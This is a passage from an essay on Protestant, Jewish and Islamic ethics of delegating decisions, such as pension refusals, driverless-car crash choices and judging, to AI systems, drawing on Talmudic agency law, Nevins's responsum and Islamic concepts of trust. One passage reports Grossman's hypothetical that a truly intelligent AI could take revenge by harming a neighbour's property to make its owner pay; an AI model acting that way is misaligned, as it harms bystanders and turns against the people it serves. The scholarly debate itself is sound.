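The first half of the third premise appears in *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned evangelical statement that grew out of a personal blog in 2026 and has no church backing. It denies that machines can sin, obey or "bear guilt". It doesn't discuss whether a machine could be forgiven, but the Lifeway statement denies that AI tools can experience God's message of salvation, which presumably rules out forgiveness. On this view, a system doesn't repent when developers retrain it after a bad decision or when it produces a fluent apology.

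The first premise is easier to doubt. A social worker who must decide whether to remove a child from its parents may wrong someone whatever she decides, and Bonhoeffer's account fits her position well. It is less clear what guilt a clerk risks by refusing a retirement pension to a man of forty, who is too young to qualify.

The conclusion is also narrower than a critic of automation would like, because a person could bear guilt for a decision on a machine's behalf, even though the machine can't bear it. Bonhoeffer thought people could take on guilt for wrongs they had not individually committed, and he wrote a confession in which the church accuses itself over Germany's crimes. Similarly, a government minister could perhaps accept the guilt for what a computer did in her name.

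### Answering for a tool and answering for a judgment

Suppose the head of a pension agency, a devout Baptist, installs a system that decides claims without any official looking at them. She has tested it thoroughly, and she monitors its errors and compensates the people it harms. She regards every refusal as her own decision and expects to answer to God for it.

She seems to have met the terms of Article 3, since she has not ceded her accountability to anything. The signatories' belief that God will judge people for the actions of their tools even implies that a person can answer for what a tool does. *Image and Artifact* similarly holds makers and users accountable for consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee", and warns that "the machine did it" will be no defence before Christ. On this reading, the Protestant principle permits delegation and forbids only denying responsibility for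 the result.

The best reply is that the agency's head can't answer for a judgment she never made. Answering for a decision means, at least in part, giving one's reasons for it. If a claimant asks why the agency refused her, the head can explain why she chose the system and look up which condition the claimant failed to meet. But that condition was never the head's own reason for the refusal, because she had never heard of the claimant.

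The agency's head can *answer for a tool*, which means accounting for the decision to use it, the care they took with it, and the results they should have foreseen. But they cannot *answer for a judgment*, which means accounting for how they treated a particular person's case, including what they noticed and why they decided as they did.

The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong despite the agency head's care. Suppose the system wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand, and she had good reason to believe that no other process would do better. The agency owes each of those claimants their money and an apology, but it is hard to say what she should repent of, whereas a clerk who had skimmed the file would know exactly. She has sincerely offered to bear the guilt for every refusal, but the arrangement leaves her with hardly any.

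Delegating a judgment to a machine differs from delegating it to a person because it leaves no one who can answer for the judgment. This distinction addresses the obvious objection that the heads of large agencies have never read most of the files. In Exodus 18, Moses wears himself out hearing every dispute. His father-in-law advises him to choose capable, God-fearing men who hate bribes, and Moses appoints judges for the minor disputes. He doesn't make their judgments, but each judge does make one and can answer for it.

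Even so, the reply doesn't support a general ban. It shows that nobody can answer for a judgment nobody made, but not that every case needs a new judgment. If the law grants a pension at a certain age and nobody disputes the claimant's date of birth, the legislators have already made the only judgment needed and can give their reasons. The reply is stronger where the law leaves officials something to weigh, as it did for the Australian job seekers. The department can answer for failing to update its system, but no official can explain why any one of those 964 people should have lost the money.

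The Protestant texts don't settle how often someone must answer for the judgment itself. The evangelical signatories come closest to requiring this for lethal force, although "oversight or review" might allow a person to check the decision only afterwards. The Lifeway statement is stricter about a pastor's work. It permits AI to "augment" that work, but treats overreliance on AI and outsourcing as "an abdication of the responsibility God has bestowed" on church leaders. A pastor therefore can't have a machine write his sermon, even if he takes full responsibility for every word. None of these Southern Baptist texts makes the same demand of an official who refuses someone a pension.

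## Agency and indirect action in Jewish law

The head of a pension agency who lets software refuse claims can insist that the refusals are her own. Jewish jurists have argued for centuries about whose act it is when one person sends another to do something, and who pays if it causes harm. They worked out their answers in cases about betrothals, oxen and stolen property, and Jewish writers on AI mostly start from those cases.

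### Who can be an agent

The law of agency, *shlichut*, begins from the principle that a person's agent counts as the person. The Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debate from late antiquity, derives this from Exodus 12:6, which tells the whole assembly of Israel to slaughter the Passover lamb. Only one member of each group does so, so his act must count as everyone's. An agent can likewise betroth a woman or deliver a bill of divorce with the same legal effect as if the sender had done it.

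In Jewish law, an agent must himself be subject to the law he is carrying out. In a passage that appears in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics' *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence*, Rabbi Yannai holds that anyone who sets aside the priests' share of a Jewish farmer's crop on his behalf must belong to the covenant, as the farmer does. A slave cannot receive a bill of divorce for a woman, because the laws of divorce don't apply to him. The rabbis were less strict about business than about ritual, but even in business they excluded children and anyone they thought incapable of understanding.

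No commandment applies to a computer, so it cannot be an agent under Jewish law, though it can still help. The Talmud discusses a man who must place food at a certain spot to extend the distance he may walk on the Sabbath. Sending the food by elephant or monkey is not enough, but the arrangement works if he watches the animal deliver it to a person he has asked to receive it. Later jurists called this kind of help "the act of a monkey" and used the idea to justify sending bills of divorce by courier.

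Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, infers that a machine may perform the middle part of a religious task if a person with the relevant obligation begins and completes it. This resembles decision support, but judging a case demands much more of a person than receiving a parcel from a monkey.

### Ravina and Rav Sama on the sender's liability

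The rabbis made an exception for wrongdoing, for which "there is no agency". If a man tells his friend to steal an ox and the friend does it, the friend is the thief. The friend had conflicting orders from God and the man, and he should have obeyed God. The man has still sinned by leading his friend astray, but he isn't liable for the theft.

Taken literally, this exception would let people escape liability by using something that no one could blame. In rabbinic law, a person's courtyard can acquire for him ownerless property that lands there. On page 10b of the Talmudic tractate Bava Metzia, two Babylonian rabbis explain why a man whose courtyard "acquires" a neighbour's goat can't say that the courtyard stole it.

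Ravina says that the exception protects a sender only if the agent also had a duty not to commit the wrong. A courtyard has no duties, so its owner is liable. Someone objects that wives and slaves did not have to pay the fine for theft either, which would make a man liable whenever he sent his wife to steal. The reply is that she does have a duty not to steal, but has no property of her own to pay with, and she must pay if she is later divorced. Rav Sama says instead that the exception protects a sender only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard cannot refuse what is put in it, so its owner is liable on this view too.

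The two tests usually give the same result, but the Talmud describes a case in which they differ. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but an ordinary Israelite may. In this case, a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorced woman on his behalf. The priest is liable under Ravina's test, because the prohibition doesn't apply to his agent, but not under Rav Sama's, because the agent could have refused.

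If a lender's debt-collection program took money from the account of a woman who owed nothing, Ravina and Rav Sama would both hold the lender liable, Ravina because the program has no duty not to steal and Rav Sama because it could not decline to act. Nevins reaches the same result for a driverless car that kills a pedestrian. He thinks whipping the car would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard, so liability stays with a human being, but he leaves open whether that is the user, the seller or the manufacturer.

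Ravina's test will give this answer however capable software becomes, unless Jews come to believe that God's commandments apply to machines. Rav Sama's test has become harder to apply. In 2019, Nevins wrote that autonomous machines usually followed predetermined "if…then" rules and could not refuse orders within their operating parameters. Chatbots now decline requests every day, which may be refusal in Rav Sama's sense or may only mean that the developer has narrowed what the program will do. Nevins anticipated this problem. He imagined an assistant that wouldn't drive an alcoholic to a liquor store, and allowed that such machines might eventually qualify as full moral agents. He later admitted in *Thinking about AI*, published in New Jersey Jewish News, that large language models had surprised even people who had considered the subject for years.

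The debt-collection program may also be more like a child than a courtyard. Another Talmudic passage, translated in Sefaria's *SBHC Summer Kollel*, concerns someone who sends a fire in the hands of a child or a mentally incapacitated person. If the fire does damage, the sender is exempt under human law and liable only under "the laws of Heaven". If the comparison holds, no court could make the lender pay, though he would still have to answer to God.

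Even when the agent is a competent human, jurists disagree about whether the sender is responsible if the sender knows the agent will do wrong without hesitation. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli Talmudic academy, the sixteenth-century authority Moses Isserles would hold such a sender responsible, while two later commentators would not. Someone who gives an AI agent an illegal task because it never objects is in much the same position.

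### Harm from a machine that acts on its own

Under the law of agency, a machine's user is liable because the machine is not independent. The law of damages considers how directly a person caused the harm, so any independence the machine has is a reason to hold the user less liable.

People are fully liable for damage they do with their own bodies or with a force they set in motion, such as an arrow. The rules are more lenient for damage done by their property. When an ox with no history of goring gores another animal, its owner pays half the damage, but once the ox has gored repeatedly, he pays in full. Nevins suggests that the owner of an autonomous machine might similarly owe half. On this analogy, a pension agency whose auditors had already documented thousands of wrongful refusals could hardly claim that the next one was unexpected. The accepted view treats the half payment as a fine,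 and a person who admits to conduct that carries a fine does not have to pay it. Nevins points out that a car owner who reported a crash might therefore owe nothing.

Jewish law also distinguishes two kinds of indirect causation. *Grama* is indirect harm for which a court cannot award damages, such as leaving poison where a neighbour's animal eats it. *Garmi* is indirect harm close enough to create liability, such as burning a neighbour's record of a debt. Jurists have never agreed on exactly where the line falls. Nevins's working test is that damage counts as garmi if it is direct, immediate and certain, and he expects accidents with autonomous vehicles to meet none of these conditions. Similarly, according to an article in Jewish Vues, most harm from AI is likely to count as grama, because the systems act unpredictably or semi-independently.

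The Israeli rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka made the fullest case for exempting the user in a 2018 article. They relied partly on Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, and his discussion of work with animals on the Sabbath. He regarded a yoked ox as a tool in the ploughman's hand, but thought a donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to its driver. Sprung and Malka think a driverless car resembles the donkey, because the passenger names a destination and the car decides when to stop, turn and change route. They add that people who use the roads accept some risk, as two runners in a park do, and that a passenger is not at fault if the authorities consider the car safe.

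In *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, Grossman (2024), who has served as a judge in Orthodox rabbinic courts, is unsure about this last point. Grossman notes that Nahmanides would hold a man liable for damage he causes when an extraordinary wind blows him off a roof. It is hard to see why the passenger should be treated more leniently.

The owner of a machine with human-level intelligence might not be liable for the damage it does. In the Mishnah, the early rabbinic code on which the Talmud comments, owners pay for damage by their oxen but not by their slaves, because a slave has a mind of his own and, if his master angered him, could burn a neighbour's grain to make the master pay. Grossman argues that a truly intelligent AI could take revenge in the same way, so its owner should not be liable either. He also finds no technical basis for holding its maker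 liable, since the maker has handed it over to someone else.

Under these precedents, the owner of a tool is fully liable for what he does with it, the owner of a previously harmless ox pays half, and the owner of a slave pays nothing. Applied to machines, these rules would have the peculiar result that owners owe less as their machines become more capable. In his responsum, Nevins writes that AI "functions like a tool" when he explains why people remain liable, but he calls autonomous machines "not mere tools" when he discusses the Sabbath.

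Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox scholar who headed Yeshivat Har Etzion, warned of this gap near the end of his life. In a passage that Nevins translates, he wrote that technology increasingly allows people to do severe harm by means too indirect to meet the traditional criteria for liability. "A skilled and brilliant thief" could commit the perfect robbery and owe nothing. Rabbis had sometimes permitted the use of automatic systems on the Sabbath because the systems operate independently, and Lichtenstein asked whether they would now excuse theft and injury on the same grounds. He told them they had the authority to close the gap and urged them to use it.

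Grossman reports that some jurists explain garmi as a penalty that the early rabbis created to stop people from freely damaging one another's property, so later rabbis could presumably create another for AI. But the seventeenth-century commentator Shabbetai ha-Kohen objected to extending the penalty beyond the cases in the Talmud. A contemporary judge, Mendel Shafran, was bolder when an obstetrician's negligence left a baby disabled. He allowed the family to sue in a secular court for more than Jewish law would award, reasoning that otherwise doctors could treat observant patients as carelessly as they liked.

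### The Nevins responsum

Nevins shares Lichtenstein's worry and suggests that rabbis should be lenient about ritual but stricter about actions that can hurt other people. In his responsum, which the Conservative law committee approved by 18 votes to none, he asks three questions. Are Jews liable under religious law for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath? Should engineers build Jewish ethical principles into autonomous systems and let them make life-or-death decisions? Could a robot perform a commandment, or count as a person or even a Jew?

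Nevins rules that Jews should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath, but the prohibition is of the mildest kind and gives way to illness, human dignity or the needs of a commandment. He allows robots to assist with a ritual, for example by fetching a prayer book, but says this does not make them people or Jews. He compares them to the golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, whom an early modern rabbi refused to count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer.

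Nevins's ruling on life and death is an objection from standing. He says that autonomous systems may process information better than people and help them avoid common moral failures, but that only humans have "the right and the responsibility" to make these decisions. He rules that people must supervise AI systems and authorise any lethal action in transport, medicine or war. He says much less about decisions such as refusing a pension. He mentions loans and parole as areas where algorithms may absorb social bias, which is an objection from performance.

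### The canteen and the car

Nevins uses a story in the Talmud to decide what a car should do when someone is likely to die. Two people are walking in the desert, and one of them has a canteen. If they share the water, both will die, but if one drinks it all, he may reach a settlement. Ben Petora says that they should share it, so that neither has to watch the other die. Rabbi Akiva disagrees. He infers from Leviticus 25:36, which says that your brother should live "with you", that your own life comes first.

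In another story, a man tells Rava that the governor of his town has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava says that the man must let himself be killed, and asks him, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?"

If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by driving off the road, which would probably kill its passenger, Akiva's principle favours the passenger and Rava's seems to favour the pedestrian. Nevins reconciles the two principles using a ruling by Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust. Oshry held that people may save themselves even if this leaves someone else in danger, but may not actively kill. He used this reasoning to justify distributing work permits to half of the ghetto's workers, although doing so made the others more likely to die.

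Nevins proposes a rule for the car in three steps:

1. If there is a risk of collision, the car should try to avoid danger to everyone, by swerving, slowing down or accelerating.
2. If it can't avoid a collision, it should avoid killing or seriously injuring anyone, even at the cost of damage to property.
3. If it can't avoid a risk of death, it should put its own occupants first. It should not swerve off the road to spare a pedestrian unless the risk to them is small, but it should still brake or change lanes to reduce the danger to the pedestrian.

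The third step is the weakest. The man with the canteen walks away from someone dying of thirst, whereas the passenger's own car is about to hit the pedestrian. Staying on course counts as passive only if one ignores how the pedestrian came to be in danger. Nevins also concedes that Akiva and Rava were talking to people, and that a machine has no "skin in the game".

### The emergency exception

Nevins adds that people should be consulted in any life-or-death situation, unless the delay would endanger life. In a collision there is never time to consult anyone, so the rule seems to have no effect for cars. The formal rulings at the end of the responsum require human authorisation for lethal actions in transport but omit the exception for delay.

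People arguably authorised the car's action when they programmed the three steps. But if that satisfies Nevins's rule, the rule permits almost any delegation, as long as somebody approved the instructions.

It makes more sense to admit that the car acts without a human judging the case, and to excuse this because waiting would be worse. Jewish law similarly lets people do forbidden work on the Sabbath to save a life, but the work remains forbidden when no life is at risk. The exception for cars does not support refusing pensions automatically, since a claim can wait for an official.

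On this reading the rule still holds, but it is less absolute than it sounds. If machines could never have the standing to decide matters of life and death, they would not gain it when time is short. Nevins's position is closer to the view that humans have a strong duty to make such decisions whenever they can.

The exception is more dangerous in war, because armies can create the shortage of time by building faster weapons. A general might argue that soldiers would die while waiting for human approval. Nevins acknowledges that requiring approval puts an army at a disadvantage, but he still forbids autonomous weapons to use lethal force against people without human direction, though he accepts automatic defences against missiles. He doesn't explain why the danger of delay justifies letting a car act without approval but not a weapon. The best reason is probably that the weapon is selecting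 someone to kill, whereas the car is designed to avoid killing anyone.

### Orthodox and later views

Orthodox rabbis have proposed other rules for the same collision. J. David Bleich, whose analysis Grossman quotes, focuses on the programmer because the person in the car cannot intervene. He regards programming as rescuing future victims in advance, so a programmer may choose to save the larger number. But he holds that Akiva's principle applies if the owner's life is at stake, so a buyer may demand a car that puts the owner first, even against a busload of people. Sprung is more willing to count lives, and thinks it may be possible to design cars simply to improve everyone's overall chance of survival.

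In Grossman's account, both rabbis assume that the car will act without a human decision at the moment of the crash, but they disagree about what people may program it to do.

In *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi and philosopher, attributes most of the fear of machines that make decisions to a phobia about losing human sovereignty. He accepts that there is room for regulation but rejects the assumption that a machine is by nature worse than a person, and he expects that machines will sometimes be better. His position leaves room for objections about how well a machine decides, but very little for the objection that a machine lacks the standing to decide.

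Nevins has continued to defend the distinction between people and machines. In a lecture reported in The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, he based it on embodied experiences such as joy, pain and shame at one's own mistakes.

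## Trust and stewardship in Islamic ethics

In the Talmud's discussion, a courtyard cannot be a thief because it has no duties. Muslim writers make a similar argument about machines, but start from a passage in the Qur'an where human beings accept a duty that the heavens and the earth decline.

### The trust and the khalifa

*Amanah*, or trust, is what God has placed in people's care and will hold them accountable for. In Qur'an 33:72, God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which fear it and refuse. Humans accept it, and the verse describes them as unjust and ignorant. The next verse is about punishment and mercy.

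The verse doesn't explain what the trust was. Al-Tabari, whose commentary collected earlier opinions around the year 900, reports that some people took it to mean the religious duties God imposes, and others whatever people entrust to one another. He preferred to include both. Ibn Kathir, in the fourteenth century, thought the various opinions all amounted to accepting God's commands along with the reward or punishment that follows. Al-Zamakhshari, a twelfth-century commentator, treated the offer to the mountains as a figure of speech for the weight of the burden. The argument about machines works only if the trust covers duties to other people as well as worship, whether or not the offer to the mountains is read literally.

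Qur'an 4:58 commands people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them and to be just when they judge between others. Al-Tabari thought it chiefly addressed rulers. The Damascus jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) built a treatise on government around it, arguing that public office is itself a trust and that a ruler must give each post to the fittest person he can find.

*Khilafah*, the human role as steward or deputy on earth, comes from Qur'an 2:30, where God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth. The word can mean someone who comes after another or someone who acts for another. Ibn Kathir preferred the first meaning and read the verse as describing generations of people who follow one another. Other commentators thought that humans succeeded the jinn, invisible beings who had lived on earth before them. Al-Baghawi, in the twelfth century, held that Adam was God's deputy,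 charged with carrying out God's judgments. But al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist, reports that most scholars refused to call a ruler God's deputy because, they argued, only someone who is absent or dies needs one. In 1990, the Sudanese scholar Jaafar Sheikh Idris also argued against reading *khalifa* as God's deputy.

Modern documents on AI rarely discuss this dispute. The *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), from the human rights commission of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC-IPHRC), calls mankind God's "Viceregent" without comment. If "successor" is the right reading of Qur'an 2:30, the verse has little bearing on algorithms. The argument from trust would still hold, because 4:58 and the sayings of Muhammad can support it without any claim that humans stand in for God.

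### Taklif and legal capacity

*Taklif*, the state of being bound by God's commands, applies to sane adults whom the message has reached. According to a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or actions), the pen that records deeds does not write against the sleeper, the child or the insane. Muslims traditionally hold that taklif also applies to the jinn, so a being need not be human to be bound. For taklif to apply to a machine, the machine would need reason, a will and, presumably, some sign that God was addressing it.

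Jurists divide *ahliyyah*, or legal capacity, into the capacity to have rights and obligations and the capacity to act with legal effect. A newborn has the first and can therefore inherit a house, but cannot sell it because the second requires understanding. Capacity can also vary among adults, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy passed a resolution in 2025 on how psychological illness affects it.

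The fullest survey of how jurists apply this to AI is *Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026), a Malay-language study of 33 papers that scholars presented to the Academy in Doha. Most of those scholars refused to recognise AI as a legal subject. Ashaari and colleagues explain that a machine has no capacity to act because it lacks self-awareness, intention and consent. They hold its developers, owners, operators and users responsible instead, each according to their control, role and benefit.

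A newborn forms no intentions and a company has no mind, yet both can have rights, so denying a machine that capacity takes a different argument. One argument is that people represent a company and answer for it within a recognised structure, whereas AI remains a technical system that depends on people throughout. This seems weaker, because a legislature could give an AI system a board of directors and money to pay its debts. But the legislature could not make the system answerable to God, just as incorporation does not make a company answerable to God. The argument from trust therefore doesn't depend on whether AI ever receives legal personality.

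*Artificial intelligence and being* (The Week, 2026), an essay on Islamic cosmology, argues that because AI has neither intention nor taklif (religious obligation), it is not an intellect, and giving it authority over knowledge inverts the proper order.

### The argument from trust

Modern Muslim writers supply most of the following argument, although they don't set it out in steps:

1. Authority over other people is a trust.
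2. God will ask the trustee how he discharged it.
3. A machine cannot be asked.
4. Therefore the trustee may use a machine, but may not hand the trust over to it.

The claims about authority and the trustee have strong traditional support. When Muhammad's companion Abu Dharr asked for an official post, Muhammad told him that he was weak, that office was a trust, and that on the Day of Resurrection it would bring disgrace and regret to anyone who had not fulfilled its duties. In another hadith, Muhammad says, "Every one of you is a shepherd and is responsible for his flock." *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, applies this saying to the developers and executives who build AI. An official who uses their product would also be responsible for the people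 in her care, so if she relies on it to refuse someone a pension, both she and the people who built it may have to answer for the refusal.

A machine cannot be asked in the sense meant here, which is having to account for oneself with something at stake, even though a chatbot can be told to explain itself. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that models lack "accountable authorship". They consider the objection that scholars, too, are products of their training, and reply that a scholar still forms an intention, must stand by the reasoning behind a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. Their argument is about religious rulings, but it also applies to other decisions. Part of it could weaken as models become easier to interpret, but even a model that explained its reasoning perfectly would have nothing at stake when that reasoning was judged.

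Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, argue that automated decisions in health care, finance and the courts undermine accountability before God because they reduce human involvement and intention. Taken literally, this can't be right, because God can ask an official why she left a claim to a program as easily as why she refused it herself. But if she left it to the program, she could answer only for using the tool, like the Baptist agency head.

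The conclusion also depends on what "handing over" means. In commercial law, *amanah* has the narrower sense of property that one person holds for another, such as silver left with a neighbour. The neighbour owes nothing if thieves take it despite his care. He may lock it in a chest, but most jurists hold him liable if he leaves it with a stranger, unless the owner allowed it or there was an emergency. Software that stores records is clearly like the chest. It is harder to say whether a program that decides who receives the silver is more like the chest or the stranger, because a chest doesn't make decisions.

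In his list of a ruler's duties, al-Mawardi wrote that a ruler must look into affairs himself and must not rely on delegation while he busies himself with pleasure or even worship, because a trustworthy man may betray him. He cited the hadith about the shepherd in support. Yet much of the same book is about the ministers, governors and judges whom a ruler appoints, so al-Mawardi was condemning neglect rather than delegation itself.

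### Ordinary delegation

Islamic law has a contract for delegation, *wakala*, in which one person appoints another to act for him. An agent can buy, sell, pay debts, conclude a marriage or conduct a lawsuit, though he cannot perform the other person's daily prayers or swear an oath for him. He may also use his own judgment. Muhammad gave a man named Urwa a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and a dinar, and Muhammad prayed for a blessing on his trading.

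Wakala therefore rules out the simplest version of the argument, that a trustee must make every decision himself. But it also limits who may receive the task, because an agent must have reason. The schools disagree about whether a child old enough to understand a sale qualifies, but a machine doesn't qualify on any of their views. Most jurists also forbid an agent to pass his task to someone else without permission, unless it is too large for him or is work that a man of his standing wouldn't do himself. If humans are God's deputies, a critic of automation could try to extend that rule to them, but the inference would rest on the disputed reading of *khalifa* and would also call into question delegation between humans.

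If software cannot be an agent, its acts presumably count as its user's own. This works well enough for simple trades. Ashaari and colleagues ask whether a contract is valid when a robo-adviser, a program that invests a client's money, makes it without anyone intending that particular sale. Plausibly, the client consented in advance to any trade within certain limits. Most schools already accept sales by conduct, without a spoken offer and acceptance, and this is arguably enough for a sale by vending machine.

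Under Qur'an 4:6, guardians must test orphans as they grow up and release their property once the guardians perceive sound judgment in them. Suppose a guardian lets a program study his 19-year-old ward's spending and decide whether to release her inheritance. Even if the program is very good at predicting who will squander money, the verse requires the guardian to perceive her judgment himself, and he has not done so. If he reads the program's analysis, talks to her and then decides, he is using the program as an aid rather than delegating the decision to it.

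Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, held that guardians must hand over their wards' property when the wards turn 25, even if their judgment is still poor. A program that released the money on that date would not need to assess the ward's judgment, so it is hard to see what part of the trust the guardian would have delegated to it.

Al-Mawardi makes a similar distinction between two kinds of minister. A minister with delegated powers decides by his own judgment and needs nearly all the qualifications of a ruler. A minister of execution carries out orders and reports back, and al-Mawardi allowed even a non-Muslim to hold this post. He still required this minister to be honest, so the post isn't an exact precedent for software.

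### Resolution 258 and the state charters

None of this reasoning appears in the one ruling on AI by an international council of jurists. Resolution 258 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy permits the development and use of AI by default, on six conditions:

1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
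4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The resolution does not expressly require humans to decide anything. A program that refused pension claims correctly and openly could probably meet all six conditions. The best basis for an objection is the condition about rights, if claimants have a right to a hearing, but the resolution doesn't specify whether they do. It also leaves legal personality to a further study.

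The omission is a little surprising, because the council had reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. ICESCO, an educational and cultural organisation of Muslim states, launched the charter with the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, in September 2024. Fifty-three member states approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). ICESCO (2025) reports that its director-general also chaired the committee that drafted decisions for the Academy's session on AI.

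ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), an account for education ministers, lists human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and redress for people they harm among the charter's principles. However, a person can control a system without judging each case. For example, a minister who can suspend a pension program controls it even if no official reads the claims.

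Other official texts give different reasons for caution. The Jeddah Declaration warns that automated decisions "can blur the accountability of public officials", which is close to the concern about trust, but it presents this as a human rights problem. It also urged the Academy to study AI, ten months before Resolution 258. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes an explicit principle of human oversight and calls human judgment irreplaceable, but it says the purpose of oversight is to correct errors and biases, which is an objection based on performance.

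SDAIA's own national principles depart further from the jurists' view. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, they hold designers, vendors, owners and "the technology itself" responsible and liable. This may only be loose drafting, but read literally, it gives a machine a responsibility that most of the scholars in Doha thought it could not bear.

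The Academy returned to AI at its next session, in Putrajaya, Malaysia, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. About 275 scholars and specialists considered 139 papers on seven subjects, and committees were drafting resolutions on the final day, according to *مفتي الجمهورية يشارك فى صياغة قرارات مجمع الفقه الإسلامي الدولي بماليزيا* (على, 2026) in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7.

### Whether the concepts are too general

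Some of the sharpest complaints about generality come from people who use these concepts. ICESCO justified a new charter partly because existing ones were "exceedingly general and abstract", yet its own list includes terms as broad as wisdom, solidarity and well-being. Ashaari and colleagues found that ethics was mostly implicit in the Doha papers and call for a more systematic framework to guide fatwa institutions and policymakers. AbuTaleb and colleagues concede that the broad aims of Islamic law, such as preserving life and intellect, cannot directly regulate complex algorithms.

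Their remedy is to derive narrower aims in stages. They start with the preservation of intellect and derive an aim for digital technology, which is that AI should support human moral reasoning and not replace it. They then derive design rules from that aim, such as making a system disclose its limits. The rules are specific enough to use, but they depend heavily on the aim chosen in the middle stage. Someone who started with the preservation of life could conclude that the most accurate system should decide, at least where mistakes kill people.

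AbuTaleb and colleagues also propose weighing benefits against harms, with priority for preventing harm, but they don't apply this weighing to anything that Islamic law clearly prohibits. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether handing a trust to a machine is prohibited outright or is one harm among others. If it is only a harm, the benefits of a sufficiently good machine could outweigh it, and the objection would then concern the machine's performance, not its standing. They don't settle which applies to government decisions, and they say that definitive rulings on every case are beyond the paper's scope.

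A defender of the older concepts can reply that cases about deposits, agents and guardians make the idea of a trust specific. For example, Abu Hanifa's age limit and the Qur'an's instruction to look for sound judgment in the heir lead to different decisions about the same inheritance. Most AI charters are less specific. But in those cases somebody has already decided whether the matter needs judgment or only a rule, and calling it a trust doesn't settle that question.

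Ibn Taymiyya held that office requires both strength, meaning competence, and trustworthiness, which he traced to the fear of God. Since few people have both, he let the post determine which mattered more. He preferred a trustworthy man for a treasury, but for an army he preferred a strong commander who sins to a pious one who is weak. An advocate of automation could quote this in favour of competence, but Ibn Taymiyya was choosing between two men who would both have to answer to God.

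## Who may sit as judge in Jewish and Islamic law

Jewish and Islamic law both set qualifications for judges. A *dayan*, or rabbinic judge, usually sits with two others, while a *qadi*, or Islamic judge, traditionally sits alone and gives binding verdicts. The jurists who listed the qualifications were thinking only of human candidates, but they often gave reasons, some of which would exclude even a very accurate machine.

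### The qualifications

In the Laws of Sanhedrin, part of his code of Jewish law, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides requires each member of an ordinary court of three to have seven qualities: wisdom, humility, fear of God, a loathing for money, love of truth, the affection of other people and a good reputation. Members of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, also had to know some medicine, mathematics and astronomy, and enough about sorcery to judge cases that involved it.

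The *Shulchan Arukh*, a sixteenth-century code that Orthodox Jews still treat as authoritative, covers judges in its civil-law section, *Choshen Mishpat*. A convert may not sit on a court of three unless his mother was born Jewish, and a man who is blind in both eyes may not sit on any court. The code also excludes women and anyone who is unfit to testify.

Al-Mawardi, in *On Qadis*, lists seven conditions for a qadi:

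1. He is an adult man.
2. He is perceptive and attentive, well beyond the minimum that makes a person answerable for his acts.
3. He is free, because a slave has no authority over himself.
4. He is a Muslim.
5. He is upright, which means truthful, trustworthy and as reliable in anger as in approval.
6. He can see and hear.
7. He knows the Qur'an, the traditions about Muhammad and the interpretations of the first Muslims, and he can reason from them by analogy.

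The schools of Islamic law disagreed about several of the qualifications for a judge. Abu Hanifa let a woman judge any matter on which she could testify, and al-Tabari let her judge everything, a view that al-Mawardi rejected as contrary to consensus. Malik accepted a blind judge. According to al-Mawardi's *Ahkam as-Sultaniyya*, Abu Hanifa would also appoint a man who could not derive the law for himself, provided he consulted others. Most jurists thought such a man's judgments void.

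Modern states have dropped some of the classical conditions for judges. Malaysia's Syariah courts, which apply Islamic law to Muslims, have had women judges since 2010. The country's state laws don't spell out the classical conditions in detail, according to *Potensi Artifical Intelligence (AI) Dalam Proses Penghakiman Perbicaraan Kesalahan Jenayah Syariah* (Tuan Ibrahim, 2025), a Malay-language study of AI in Syariah criminal trials.

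### Whether a machine could meet them

Knowledge is the easiest requirement for a machine to meet. A language model can draw on more rabbinic or Islamic literature than any judge could remember. Al-Mawardi particularly wanted a qadi who was not forgetful, but he also wanted one who could resolve obscure cases. In *The Legitimacy of Using Artificial Intelligence in Verdict* (2023), Rajabi, Ezadi Fard and colleagues assessed whether AI meets the conditions for a judge in Shia law, which strongly influences the law of Iran, where they work. They conceded that AI has a better memory than a human judge, but thought that applying legal principles to new cases was too complicated for it. That objection depends on how well AI performs, and AI has improved enough since 2023 to make it much less convincing.

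Al-Mawardi held that if a ruler appoints an unlearned man as qadi, the man's decisions are void "even if they are sound and just", and both he and the ruler sin. The majority reasoned that such a man would have to copy other people's rulings. The same reasoning counts against a human qadi who signs whatever a machine drafts.

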